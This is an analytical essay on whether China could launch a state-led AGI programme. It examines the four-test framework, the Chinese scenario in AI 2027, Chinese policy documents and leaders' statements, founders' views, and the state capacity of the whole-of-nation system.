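# Could China launch a state-led AGI programme? Investment, mobilisation and state capacity

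## What a state-led AGI programme would be

A state-led AGI programme is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a national government sets the direction, pays most of the cost and controls the main computing resources. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. As of early December 2026, China had no publicly known programme of this kind. It did have large state investment plans, an industrial policy for AI and many competing private developers. Some American forecasters have imagined the government combining these into one central project.

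The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI in the strong sense just given, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many different tasks. A Chinese plan that contains the term may therefore be much less ambitious than it appears in English translation.

### Frontier models and who builds them

Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time, are the closest things to AGI today. Developers train a very large neural network on an enormous body of text. The network predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts its internal numbers slightly after each error. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Training compute is the total arithmetic involved, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

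Training compute has grown very fast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, puts OpenAI's GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much. It attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. But researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Lin Junyang, speaking as a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen models in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, guessed that American compute may be ten to a hundred times China's, and added that American laboratories put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the big training run and the experiments that come before it.

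In China, as in the United States, the developers of these models are mainly private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The e-commerce group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, TikTok's parent ByteDance makes Doubao, and the start-up Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Two more start-ups, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, have listed in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Much of the money is private too. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, ByteDance arranged a syndicated loan of $29.6 billion as it raised its capital spending towards $70 billion, and Alibaba decided to issue HK$80 billion in new shares, all of it to fund AI infrastructure.

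Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the domestic competition among these companies brutal. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the country's approach "managed pluralism", which fairly describes a system of many developers overseen by one government. A state-led AGI programme would keep the government's oversight but have much less pluralism.

### Four tests

An effort counts as a state-led AGI programme if it passes four tests.

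1. AGI is the stated goal. An internal order would do, though outsiders might not learn of it for some time.
2. The state directs the work: officials choose the main line of research and can stop it or turn it elsewhere.
3. The state pays most of the cost. A commercial loan that a company has to repay does not count.
4. The state controls the main compute, meaning that it decides who runs what on the country's largest collections of AI chips, whoever owns them.

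Any one of these criteria alone would be too broad. A stated goal of AGI would include OpenAI, and state funding would include any subsidised chip factory.

A national network of data centres, such as the one in Beijing's reported $295 billion plan, would meet the funding requirement for a state-led AGI programme and perhaps the compute requirement. But it would not qualify if it rented its machines to hospitals, banks and other applicants, because its goal would not be to build AGI.

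A state AGI institute, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, can meet the criteria for a state-led AGI programme on goal, direction and funding but still fall short on compute, because the big companies hold chips that it doesn't have.

A private laboratory with state shareholders does not count as state-led on direction or compute as long as its own managers decide what to train. DeepSeek is an example. Forkast reports that the company has state-backed investors and is also preparing for a stock-market listing in Shanghai.

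The compute test assumes that AGI will come from very large training runs, which some Chinese scientists doubt. *Wuhan's AI Development*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a project in Wuhan involving Huawei and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. The project aims to supplement large static models with agents that learn by interacting with a natural environment. If this approach turned out to be faster, a state institute might reach AGI with a modest share of the country's chips, and the test would not detect it. However, most people in the debate assume that scale matters, as do the companies borrowing tens of billions of dollars to pay for it.

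*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. The four tests don't require an aim of dominance, since a government might want AGI for economic growth or prestige. Barnett and Scher contrast their project with a "Light-Touch" world, much like the present one, in which companies lead. China already falls somewhere between the two. They doubt that the Light-Touch world can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important militarily and economically.

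### A ladder of forms

It helps to picture the ground between ordinary support for industry and a full state project as a ladder with four rungs.

| Form | Who decides what to build | Who pays | Who controls the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial policy | Each firm | Mostly the firms, with help from subsidies, state funds and public orders | Each firm |
| Coordinated group of firms | Officials divide the work, firms carry it out | Firms and state together | Each firm |
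| Pooled compute | Officials for work in the pool, firms for the rest | The state, for the pool | The state or an operator of its choice |
| Single state project | The state | The state | The state |

A single state project passes all four tests if its goal is AGI. Pooled compute also passes if its goal is AGI, the pool holds most of the country's AI chips, and the state directs the research done there. Industrial policy and a coordinated group of firms both fail, however generous the government is.

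Most of what China does today is industrial policy, in which the state encourages certain kinds of work but companies still choose what to build. At a press conference in early December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said China had more than 6,600 AI companies and an AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The ministry promised to support high-performance chips, basic algorithms, and research on brain-inspired AI and "world models" (systems that learn how their surroundings behave).

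China also has some pieces of the higher rungs. In October 2026 the government set up the China National Data Group, a centrally run state enterprise backed by state telecoms operators and power utilities. According to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*, the group is to bring together data that regions and industries now keep apart. That gives the state a direct role in one ingredient of AI, though with no mention of AGI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in DigiChina's *Forum* that the current five-year plan has turned towards using existing computing power more efficiently. A shortage of chips is enough to explain that shift, but the tools that let scattered data centres share work would also help anyone who later wanted to pool them for one purpose.

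A programme also need not have a launch date. A government could move up the ladder one rung at a time, for reasons that have little to do with AGI, and declare AGI as its goal only at the end.

### How the idea entered the debate

The modern version of the idea began as a prediction about the United States. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He insists that he is mainly describing what he thinks will happen, whether or not it goes well.

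In his rough scenario, models keep improving in large jumps, and scientists, executives and officials slowly come to agree that AGI is close. Then something frightens the US government, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories. He also thinks it likely that the Chinese Communist Party will by then have launched "a formidable AGI effort" of its own. The US government then decides that start-ups cannot protect such a technology from a foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of it. The laboratories merge, more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

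He does not think this has to mean nationalisation. His model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and government. That could be either pooled compute or a single state project on the ladder above, depending on who decides what to train.

He cites two precedents. In March 2020 the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending more than a tenth of its GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb took longer. Einstein wrote to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. He chose these cases because the government moved late and then very fast, and he doesn't count the alarms that produced no such response. The cases still support a narrower point, which applies to China as much as to America, that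 the absence of a programme today is weak evidence about whether one will exist in two years.

Some of his reasons apply less to China, though. Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters for free, so theft is less of a concern. Beijing also has other ways to control its companies, so it has less need of a merger to establish a chain of command.

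A few months later, on 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took up the idea in its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported, was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission set a demanding definition of AGI, as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It was much vaguer about the means. Tong's Reuters report that day, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the Commission emphasised public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. This doesn't settle who would direct the work or hold the chips, so the proposal passes the test of the goal but leaves the other three open.

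The proposal assumed a race with China, and critics asked for proof. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, said on the day of publication that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". The objection has force, because Chinese interest in AGI would not prove that China had a crash programme, and only a crash programme would give the United States a reason to start one too. But the call found a receptive audience. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners in February, described broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little for regulating the AI industry.

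### The Chinese programme in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, spells out what a Chinese programme would look like, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission did. It presents its scenario as one possible future among many. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors have since pointed out that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The leading American and Chinese companies in the scenario are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent.

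In the Chinese storyline, which begins in mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. This includes smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips that are about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with limited compute but trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary has so far favoured manufacturing over software, but hawks in the Party persuade him that China can no longer put off joining the race.

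He then starts to nationalise AI research in stages. At first the companies only have to share information. Over the following year the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent and share algorithms, data and chips. The state creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and guarded housing for the researchers. Almost half of China's AI compute goes to the collective, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

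Half of China's 12% share is 6% of the world's compute. AI 2027's summary instead puts the zone's share at 10%, or millions of chips, about as much as a single top American laboratory has. The two figures are consistent only if the zone accumulates new chips quickly. Even at 10%, China matches only one American company, and does so by denying its other developers nearly all new hardware.

Even so, the collective keeps falling behind in algorithms because its weaker models help less with research, and Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. The theft succeeds in early 2027. So in the most detailed account of a Chinese AGI programme, the programme does not reach the frontier through its own research, and centralisation gives China a place to run the model it steals.

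A reply published the same year, *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. In this scenario, China invades Taiwan in late 2026 to escape its chip shortage, and engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, wreck their own factory before it is captured. China pools its resources in an all-out attempt at AGI only after this, when nobody can get more chips, and its best model never does more than triple the speed of research. In both scenarios a shortage of compute drives Beijing to centralise, but they differ on whether China would still have resources worth pooling by then.

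### How the predictions for 2026 have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded part of its own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, with most of the qualitative predictions on track. The grading stops at the end of 2025, just before the Chinese storyline starts, so evidence on how that part has held up has to come from other sources.

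The description of China's starting position has held up well. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises a Foreign Policy article citing data from the research group Epoch AI, which put Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3 only a few months behind the leading American models. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also finds that evaluations over the past year consistently show Chinese models behind. The claim that China has 12% of the world's compute is harder to check. Lin Junyang's estimate of a gap of "one to two orders of magnitude" would give China between 1% and 9% of the two countries' combined compute, which makes 12% of the world total look a little high, but he gave that estimate offhand in a panel discussion. The compute shortage has not caused the alarm described in the story. A contributor to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says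 Chinese developers have learned to manage it.

In the story, China responds by nationalising AI research, beginning by the middle of 2026, but there is no public sign that this has happened. More companies have entered the field since then. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that have begun building large models from scratch, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the most likely counterpart to the story's DeepCent, raised at least $12 billion in October with Tencent's backing. Tencent would probably not invest in a company it expected the state to absorb soon.

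China's chip policy has been almost the opposite of the one in *AI 2027*, where the state gathers every chip it can find, including smuggled ones, for its leading developer. Trivium China (2026) reported in April that Nvidia had restarted production of its H200 chip on the strength of Chinese orders, yet the US Commerce Secretary said that none had been sold to China. Trivium thinks Beijing was keeping the chips out to protect its own chipmakers, even though this directly hurt its AI companies. The state newspaper Global Times instead blamed Nvidia's payment terms. If Trivium is right, the government chose chip independence later over faster models now. A leadership that cared about AGI but expected a long race might do the same, though this is hard to reconcile with the urgency in *AI 2027*.

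Few people seem to have expected the Party to nationalise AI research in 2026. Early that year, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a small play-money market, gave it a 9% chance of happening by the end of the year. A secret start remains possible, particularly for the information-sharing stage, which needs no construction site. Moving half of the country's AI chips to one place would be much harder to hide.

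### The scenario as five premises

*AI 2027* is one telling of a more general scenario, and a critic can reject the zone at Tianwan or the date of 2026 without touching the scenario itself. Stripped of such details, it comes to five claims:

1. China's leaders want AGI in the strong sense of the word, and want it enough to put it ahead of other uses for the same money and chips.
2. The state can raise the money and the people, and can hold them to one goal for years.
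3. Money can be turned into enough computing power, in spite of export controls (the limits that the United States and its allies place on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them), and the state can bring that power together in one project.
4. The private laboratories, which have most of the know-how, would work under central direction and would go on doing good work there.
5. One central programme would get at least as far as many competing developers.

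Beijing could launch a programme without the third and fifth of these being true, but that programme would never reach the frontier. For the scenario to matter in the way that is feared, all five have to hold. If they were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time. But they are linked, because leaders who badly wanted AGI would also spend more, let in more foreign chips and put more pressure on the laboratories. The chance of all five holding therefore depends a good deal on how much leaders want AGI.

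## Whether China's leaders want AGI

China's leaders plainly treat AI as a national priority, and they probably want AI that can handle many kinds of task. But they would start a crash programme only if they also believed that AGI in the strong sense is possible, and near enough to justify taking money and chips away from other uses now. Writers on the subject often confuse these attitudes. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, against six in the previous plan. That is good evidence that AI is a priority, but it doesn't show how soon anyone in Beijing expects AGI.

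### The dispute over 通用人工智能

Some China specialists reject the idea that 通用人工智能 is ambiguous between AGI and "general-purpose AI". Kuo interviewed two of them, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, for *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*. They trace the Chinese term to Pei Wang, who proposed it as a name for the same idea as "AGI", the term his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in the early 2000s. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and has found that writers use the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

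CSET's own translators made a different choice in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a translated news report on remarks by Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). They rendered the term as "general purpose", although Zhu has made AGI his life's work. So the English wording is a poor guide to what a Chinese speaker had in mind. Johanna Costigan, also in DigiChina's forum, thinks the term describes an AI tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence.

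The term's origin and Hannas and Chang's reading of how Chinese writers generally use it do not settle what the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, meant when it adopted the term in April 2023. The best clue is an opinion article published a couple of months later in the People's Daily, the Party's own newspaper. According to ChinaTalk, the article referred to the Politburo meeting and distinguished specialised AI from 通用人工智能. The author described the latter as AI that can do several tasks, and thought it was still at an early stage.

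That supports the modest reading for 2023, but the modest reading fits less well in 2026, when the five-year plan called for exploring paths towards 通用人工智能. By then several Chinese companies were selling models that could translate, write software and answer legal questions. If the drafters had meant only AI with many uses, little would have been left to explore. They probably meant something beyond existing models, though not necessarily AGI in the strong sense.

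### What the documents commit China to

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aims for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also aims for a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi said that the core industries of the "smart economy" had already reached that size (Xi, *Full text*, 2026). If he was counting the same industries, China met the target about four years early. The plan's list of goals has no such target for AGI.

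Some phrases in the plan do point towards AGI. Matthew Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, cites a research topic he translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". DigiChina translates what appears to be the same phrase as "common AI data models and theories", one item in a long list. Johnson also cites a call for AI with strong "generalization capabilities". But in machine learning, generalisation usually means coping with examples that were not in the training data, which even a program that only recognises cats has to do. The plan also calls for systems combining people and machines whose learning and thinking would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", a passage that Johnson doesn't quote but that would support his argument better.

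The state then spent little on anything of the kind. According to ChinaTalk, its AI "megaproject" of those years spent about $300 million across dozens of small research projects. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one of the plan's translators described it as a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot".

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") and of an "innovation ecosystem" for it. According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time that China's top leaders had used the term. The industry ministry then made the technology a focus of a funding round, along with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips each by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of 100,000 chips. The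 ministry did not act as though it had been told to build AGI, whatever the Politburo had meant.

Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. He urged his colleagues to seize the initiative, and asked for advances in basic theory and a Chinese base of chips and software that did not depend on foreigners. Johnson calls this a "tacit endorsement" of AGI. In his footnotes, he also quotes a call from the session for an innovation system led by companies, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to put the laboratories under central direction.

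That August, the State Council issued its opinions on "AI+", the policy of putting AI to work throughout the economy. According to the forum post *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, they set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for intelligent devices and AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. The policy's horizon is 2035, and a Chinese technology site translated by ChinAI (2025) looked forward to a country "fully AI-ized" within ten years. The adoption targets shape what officials do, because a ministry can count how many offices have installed an AI agent, and an official who must show progress by 2027 will buy something that works now.

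The five-year plan of March 2026, which runs to 2030, has the highest standing of these documents and the clearest reference to AGI, though the reference is brief. The Chinese sentence, reproduced in the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, encourages work on multimodal systems, agents, robots and swarm intelligence, then adds the clause about exploring paths to AGI. The post criticises the plan for giving AGI less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and suggests that the drafters don't understand what AGI would mean. They may instead have understood this but thought AGI was a long way off. Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says in the same forum that the plan also mentions exploring very large computing clusters. An AGI programme would need such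 clusters, as would a cloud service for hospitals and factories.

### What Xi said in 2026

Xi has often spoken about AI and about concentrating resources, sometimes on the same occasion. On 20 January he told senior officials that AI was an "epoch-making" technological change and called for a whole-of-nation approach to the bottlenecks in China's technology industry. But he warned them not to rush in "blindly or recklessly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report.

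On 9 February Xi visited a technology park in Beijing, where he looked at displays of AI and robotics, according to China Daily's *Xi visits people in Beijing ahead of Spring Festival* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi stresses sci-tech self-reliance in building modern socialist country* (2026) reports that he urged the country to "concentrate strength for major undertakings" and to pool its best resources for breakthroughs. He was talking about science and technology in general, not ordering an AGI project. The 2017 plan used nearly the same words, and it did not lead to an AGI project.

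In his Shanghai speech in July, he made four proposals, which covered openness and industrial use, security, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. None was about AGI. Later that month the Politburo called for AI+ to be implemented thoroughly and for new forms of the "intelligent economy", according to the Chinese outlet Jiemian News.

The most important statement since then is a set of guidelines that the Party and the cabinet issued in October, described in Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The guidelines promise breakthroughs in AI theory and more computing power, and they invoke the "new nationwide system" for developing landmark products. They also warn against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and officials responsible for major losses from blind investment will have to answer for them. An official who bet a province's budget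 on AGI would now be risking his career. The leadership could exempt a central project from these rules, but a government about to divert a large part of its resources to AGI would be unlikely to issue such warnings.

### The case that AGI is already central

Johnson thinks that Beijing is pursuing breakthroughs in general models and wide use of AI together, each in support of the other. Wide use brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs give China control of the most important technology. His argument therefore does not require every document to mention AGI. On this view, it is a mistake to count every mention of factories or hospitals as evidence against an interest in AGI, because using AI in such places helps to fund its pursuit.

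He also cites the actions of state institutions. The Beijing city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the founding of BIGAI in 2020, before ChatGPT made such ambitions popular. In 2023 the city published measures for pooling computing power, building platforms to evaluate AGI and exploring new routes to it. Anhui province had its own three-year plan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and in April 2025 Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied, spatial and brain-inspired intelligence.

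This does show that parts of the Chinese state want general AI, and have wanted it for years. Johnson's case is weaker for national policy than for the institutes. He dates AGI's entry into industrial strategy to the industry ministry's meeting of June 2025, but that meeting discussed 通用大模型 ("general large models"), meaning models like Qwen that companies already sell. He quotes the AI+ opinions at length, but the passages are about agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies, and none of them contains the term for AGI. He calls these "AGI-adjacent" in one place and "applied AGI" in another. The opinions read as an ambitious policy for using today's agents, unless one already believes that those agents lead straight to AGI.

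BIGAI is awkward evidence on whether China's leaders want AGI. Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task". He wants an agent that learns many tasks from little experience, as a child does, whereas the companies train on enormous amounts of text. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* he describes Tong Tong, a simulated child who began in a small room with toys on a desktop. Her developers later gave her an apartment, a family and a kindergarten, and she now solves problems in a virtual town. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent, but she does simulated household chores and is nowhere near AGI in the strong sense. The Wuhan project shares part of Zhu's approach.

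Hannas and Chang insist that China and the West have the same "endgame". The work of Zhu and the Wuhan researchers is good evidence for that, but much weaker evidence of the kind of race American forecasters fear, because the researchers' methods don't need most of the country's chips. If their approach worked, China could reach AGI without a crash programme. As long as it remains unproven, the state can fund it cheaply alongside everything else.

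### The case that policy is about applications

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. It sided with the Skeptic, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project. Xi had talked in the abstract about repeating the mobilisation that gave China its nuclear weapons and first satellite, but had not applied the idea to AGI.

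One of the Skeptic's arguments was that China lacked belief in AGI more than it lacked hardware, because it had spread its AI chips over many small, underused data centres. By one estimate, it added more than a million chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. The Believer answered that export controls had kept the best chips out and that China would build big clusters if it could. Beijing's apparent reluctance to let in Nvidia's H200 chips during 2026 has made that answer harder to defend.

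RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reaches a similar view of Beijing's aims from its industrial policy. People in Washington sometimes speak of a "race to AGI", while officials in Beijing discuss AI in terms of its economic and industrial uses. They aim for a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of added value elsewhere in the economy. RAND also includes military capabilities among the leaders' aims. More recently, the New York Times also reported that Xi's leadership puts near-term uses ahead of AGI, according to the Greek site Enikos. It mentions China's ageing, shrinking population as one motive, which gives the country a reason to want robots even without AGI.

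Johnson would reply, correctly, that heavy spending on applications does not rule out a serious interest in AGI. ChinaTalk's Believer also cites Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. In February 2025 Gao wrote in the People's Daily that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and that AI was the commanding height of competition between great powers. Someone with access to Xi evidently takes strong AI seriously. But as the head of a laboratory, Gao has good reason to tell the state that his field is decisive, and there is no public sign that Xi has adopted his view of the timing.

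The possibility of a secret programme is a harder problem for the sceptics. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort, but *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports that he admitted he could not see into the defence sector. The article it translates comes from the Chinese military's newspaper, so people in or near the armed forces are at least thinking about AGI. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese officials talk about AGI much less than Americans do, which leads foreigners to speculate about a hidden Manhattan Project. Their saying little is poor evidence for such a project, because a government with no plan would also say little. It also limits how much anyone can conclude from public speeches.

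China's leaders probably want AGI, in roughly the way that many governments want fusion power. They fund research, mention it in long-term plans and would welcome success. But nothing they have said or done in public up to late 2026 suggests that they would take resources from other projects to pursue it. This could change faster than a five-year plan would imply, since they mainly lack the belief that AGI is near, and one impressive model could convince them.

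### What company founders say

Founders speak much more openly about AGI than officials do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Yan Junjie of MiniMax has compared pursuing it to the Long March. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made a commercial case, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AI able to do more than 80% of what people can do would create the world's largest industry. By September 2025 he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

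Other executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI pulled back from building foundation models. Zhu thinks most people in companies who talk about AGI are using the word to raise money. According to Geopolitechs, such statements about AGI are often personal opinions, and colleagues at the same company may define the term differently.

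Johnson uses Wu's remarks as evidence that the "Party-state" now regards general intelligence as attainable. But Wu runs a listed company and was addressing customers and investors. Liang's experience suggests that a founder's ambition may count for little in Beijing. He met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, reportedly to discuss the annual work report. The published report included AI+, as the previous year's had, and a promise of wider use of large models and AI-enabled phones. ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that if Liang had asked for a push towards AGI, he seems to have got nothing.

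The founders' enthusiasm is still indirectly relevant to the first premise. If China's leaders decided they wanted AGI, they would not have to persuade the country's best engineers that it was worth pursuing, though those engineers might not be willing to pursue it under state direction.

### Fear of losing control

Chinese leaders now speak regularly about keeping AI under human control. In Shanghai, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be "always under human control". According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he raised the subject again with President Trump at the White House in September and proposed that the two countries keep talking about the risks. The October guidelines repeat the call for warning and emergency systems.

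Some of this vocabulary is older than the current worries, and Chinese officials use "controllable" in more than one sense. When Xi called for "autonomous and controllable" hardware and software in April 2025, he meant technology that foreigners could not cut off. The 2017 plan already promised "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in a paragraph that also covered jobs and privacy. A speech about controllable AI may not be about AI escaping human control at all. Xi's words in Shanghai come closer to describing that risk, but they also cover misuse by people.

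ChinaTalk's Believer took concern about catastrophic risk among Chinese thinkers as a sign that they believe in transformative AI, since people would not worry about a technology they expected to fail. This inference is reasonable for scientists who say that AGI could threaten humanity, but weaker for officials, who may want warning systems for AI for much the same reasons they want them for floods and epidemics.

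The Skeptic drew the opposite conclusion from the government's caution, arguing that a country in a race would not behave this way. Baidu showed a first version of its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to open it to the public. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". But the licence held up only the public release, and Baidu could go on training models while it waited. A state project whose results stayed inside the government would not need such a licence. The delay shows that the Party worries about what chatbots tell its citizens, but it is much weaker evidence of how the Party would treat research that citizens could not see.

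Fear of losing control could even make a central programme more attractive. Johnson expects Beijing to tie advanced AI closely to the Party's internal security priorities. Licences and inspections could be enough for that while leaders thought AGI was far off. If they came to think it was near, they might not want half a dozen private companies to build it first, and centralising the work would be an obvious way to monitor it. They could also try to slow everyone down through an agreement with Washington, an option that Xi's offer of talks leaves open.

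## State capacity and the whole-of-nation system

If China's leaders decided they wanted AGI soon, they would still need a government able to carry out that decision. Political scientists call this ability state capacity, and the scenario's second premise depends on it.

### What state capacity is

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power that are often conflated, despotic and infrastructural. Despotic power is rulers' ability to act without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout society and across its whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do what he liked with any subject, but most of his subjects lived far out of his reach. A modern democracy can't execute its critics, but it can tax nearly everyone's wages at source.

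Despotic and infrastructural power can trade off against each other. Mann thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, and that neither mobilised its people in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. So the Party's freedom to detain an executive is poor evidence that it could run a large research programme.

For a programme of that kind, state capacity comes down to four abilities:

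1. Raising resources, which for AGI means money, chips, electricity and researchers.
2. Gathering information. Officials have to know who holds the chips, which researchers are good and whether a project is really making progress.
3. Coordinating agencies, so that ministries and provinces don't work against each other.
4. Securing compliance from companies and officials who might otherwise only go through the motions.

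China's size mainly helps the government raise money, because a large economy gives it more to tax and borrow. But size also means more provinces to coordinate and more local reports to check. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, in a policy brief for IGCC and MERICS, research institutes in California and Berlin, writes that Beijing doesn't trust local data on how strong Chinese businesses are. It looks at their exports instead, because foreign customers have no reason to make local officials look good, but it would have no such outside check on a secret laboratory.

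### How the whole-of-nation system works

The whole-of-nation system (举国体制) is the Chinese practice of concentrating national resources on a single goal. The phrase also describes how China selects and trains its Olympic athletes. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) points out that the term is vague about mechanisms. In the original version of the system, the central government took the best people and the scarcest materials from wherever they were, formed them into teams and made every team answer to the project.

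Today, Xi and the Party's Central Committee choose the goals, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*. Below them is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in March 2023 to deal with poor coordination. Caixin Global (2023) reported that month that research tasks were scattered among many ministries, each with its own plans and projects. The commission replaced several "leading small groups" under the State Council. Those groups mostly coordinated, but Naughton and colleagues expected the commission to make policy, issue documents in its own name and have other bodies, including the State Council, adjust to its decisions.

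*China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes the rest of the chain. The commission decides on major national projects and deploys the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology acts as its secretariat, drafting detailed plans and supervising the work. Before the reform the ministry had 364 posts, or more than 1,000 staff including affiliated bodies. That is large for a Party commission's office but small for one that must judge all of Chinese science. By mid-2024 more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor. About two dozen consortia do much of the work, each led by a state-owned company and made up of universities, research institutes and private companies.

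If Beijing followed this pattern for AGI, a state telecoms operator might end up in charge of DeepSeek's engineers. The government also has a looser method, which it calls "unveiling the list", in which it publishes a technical problem and funds an institute that offers to solve it.

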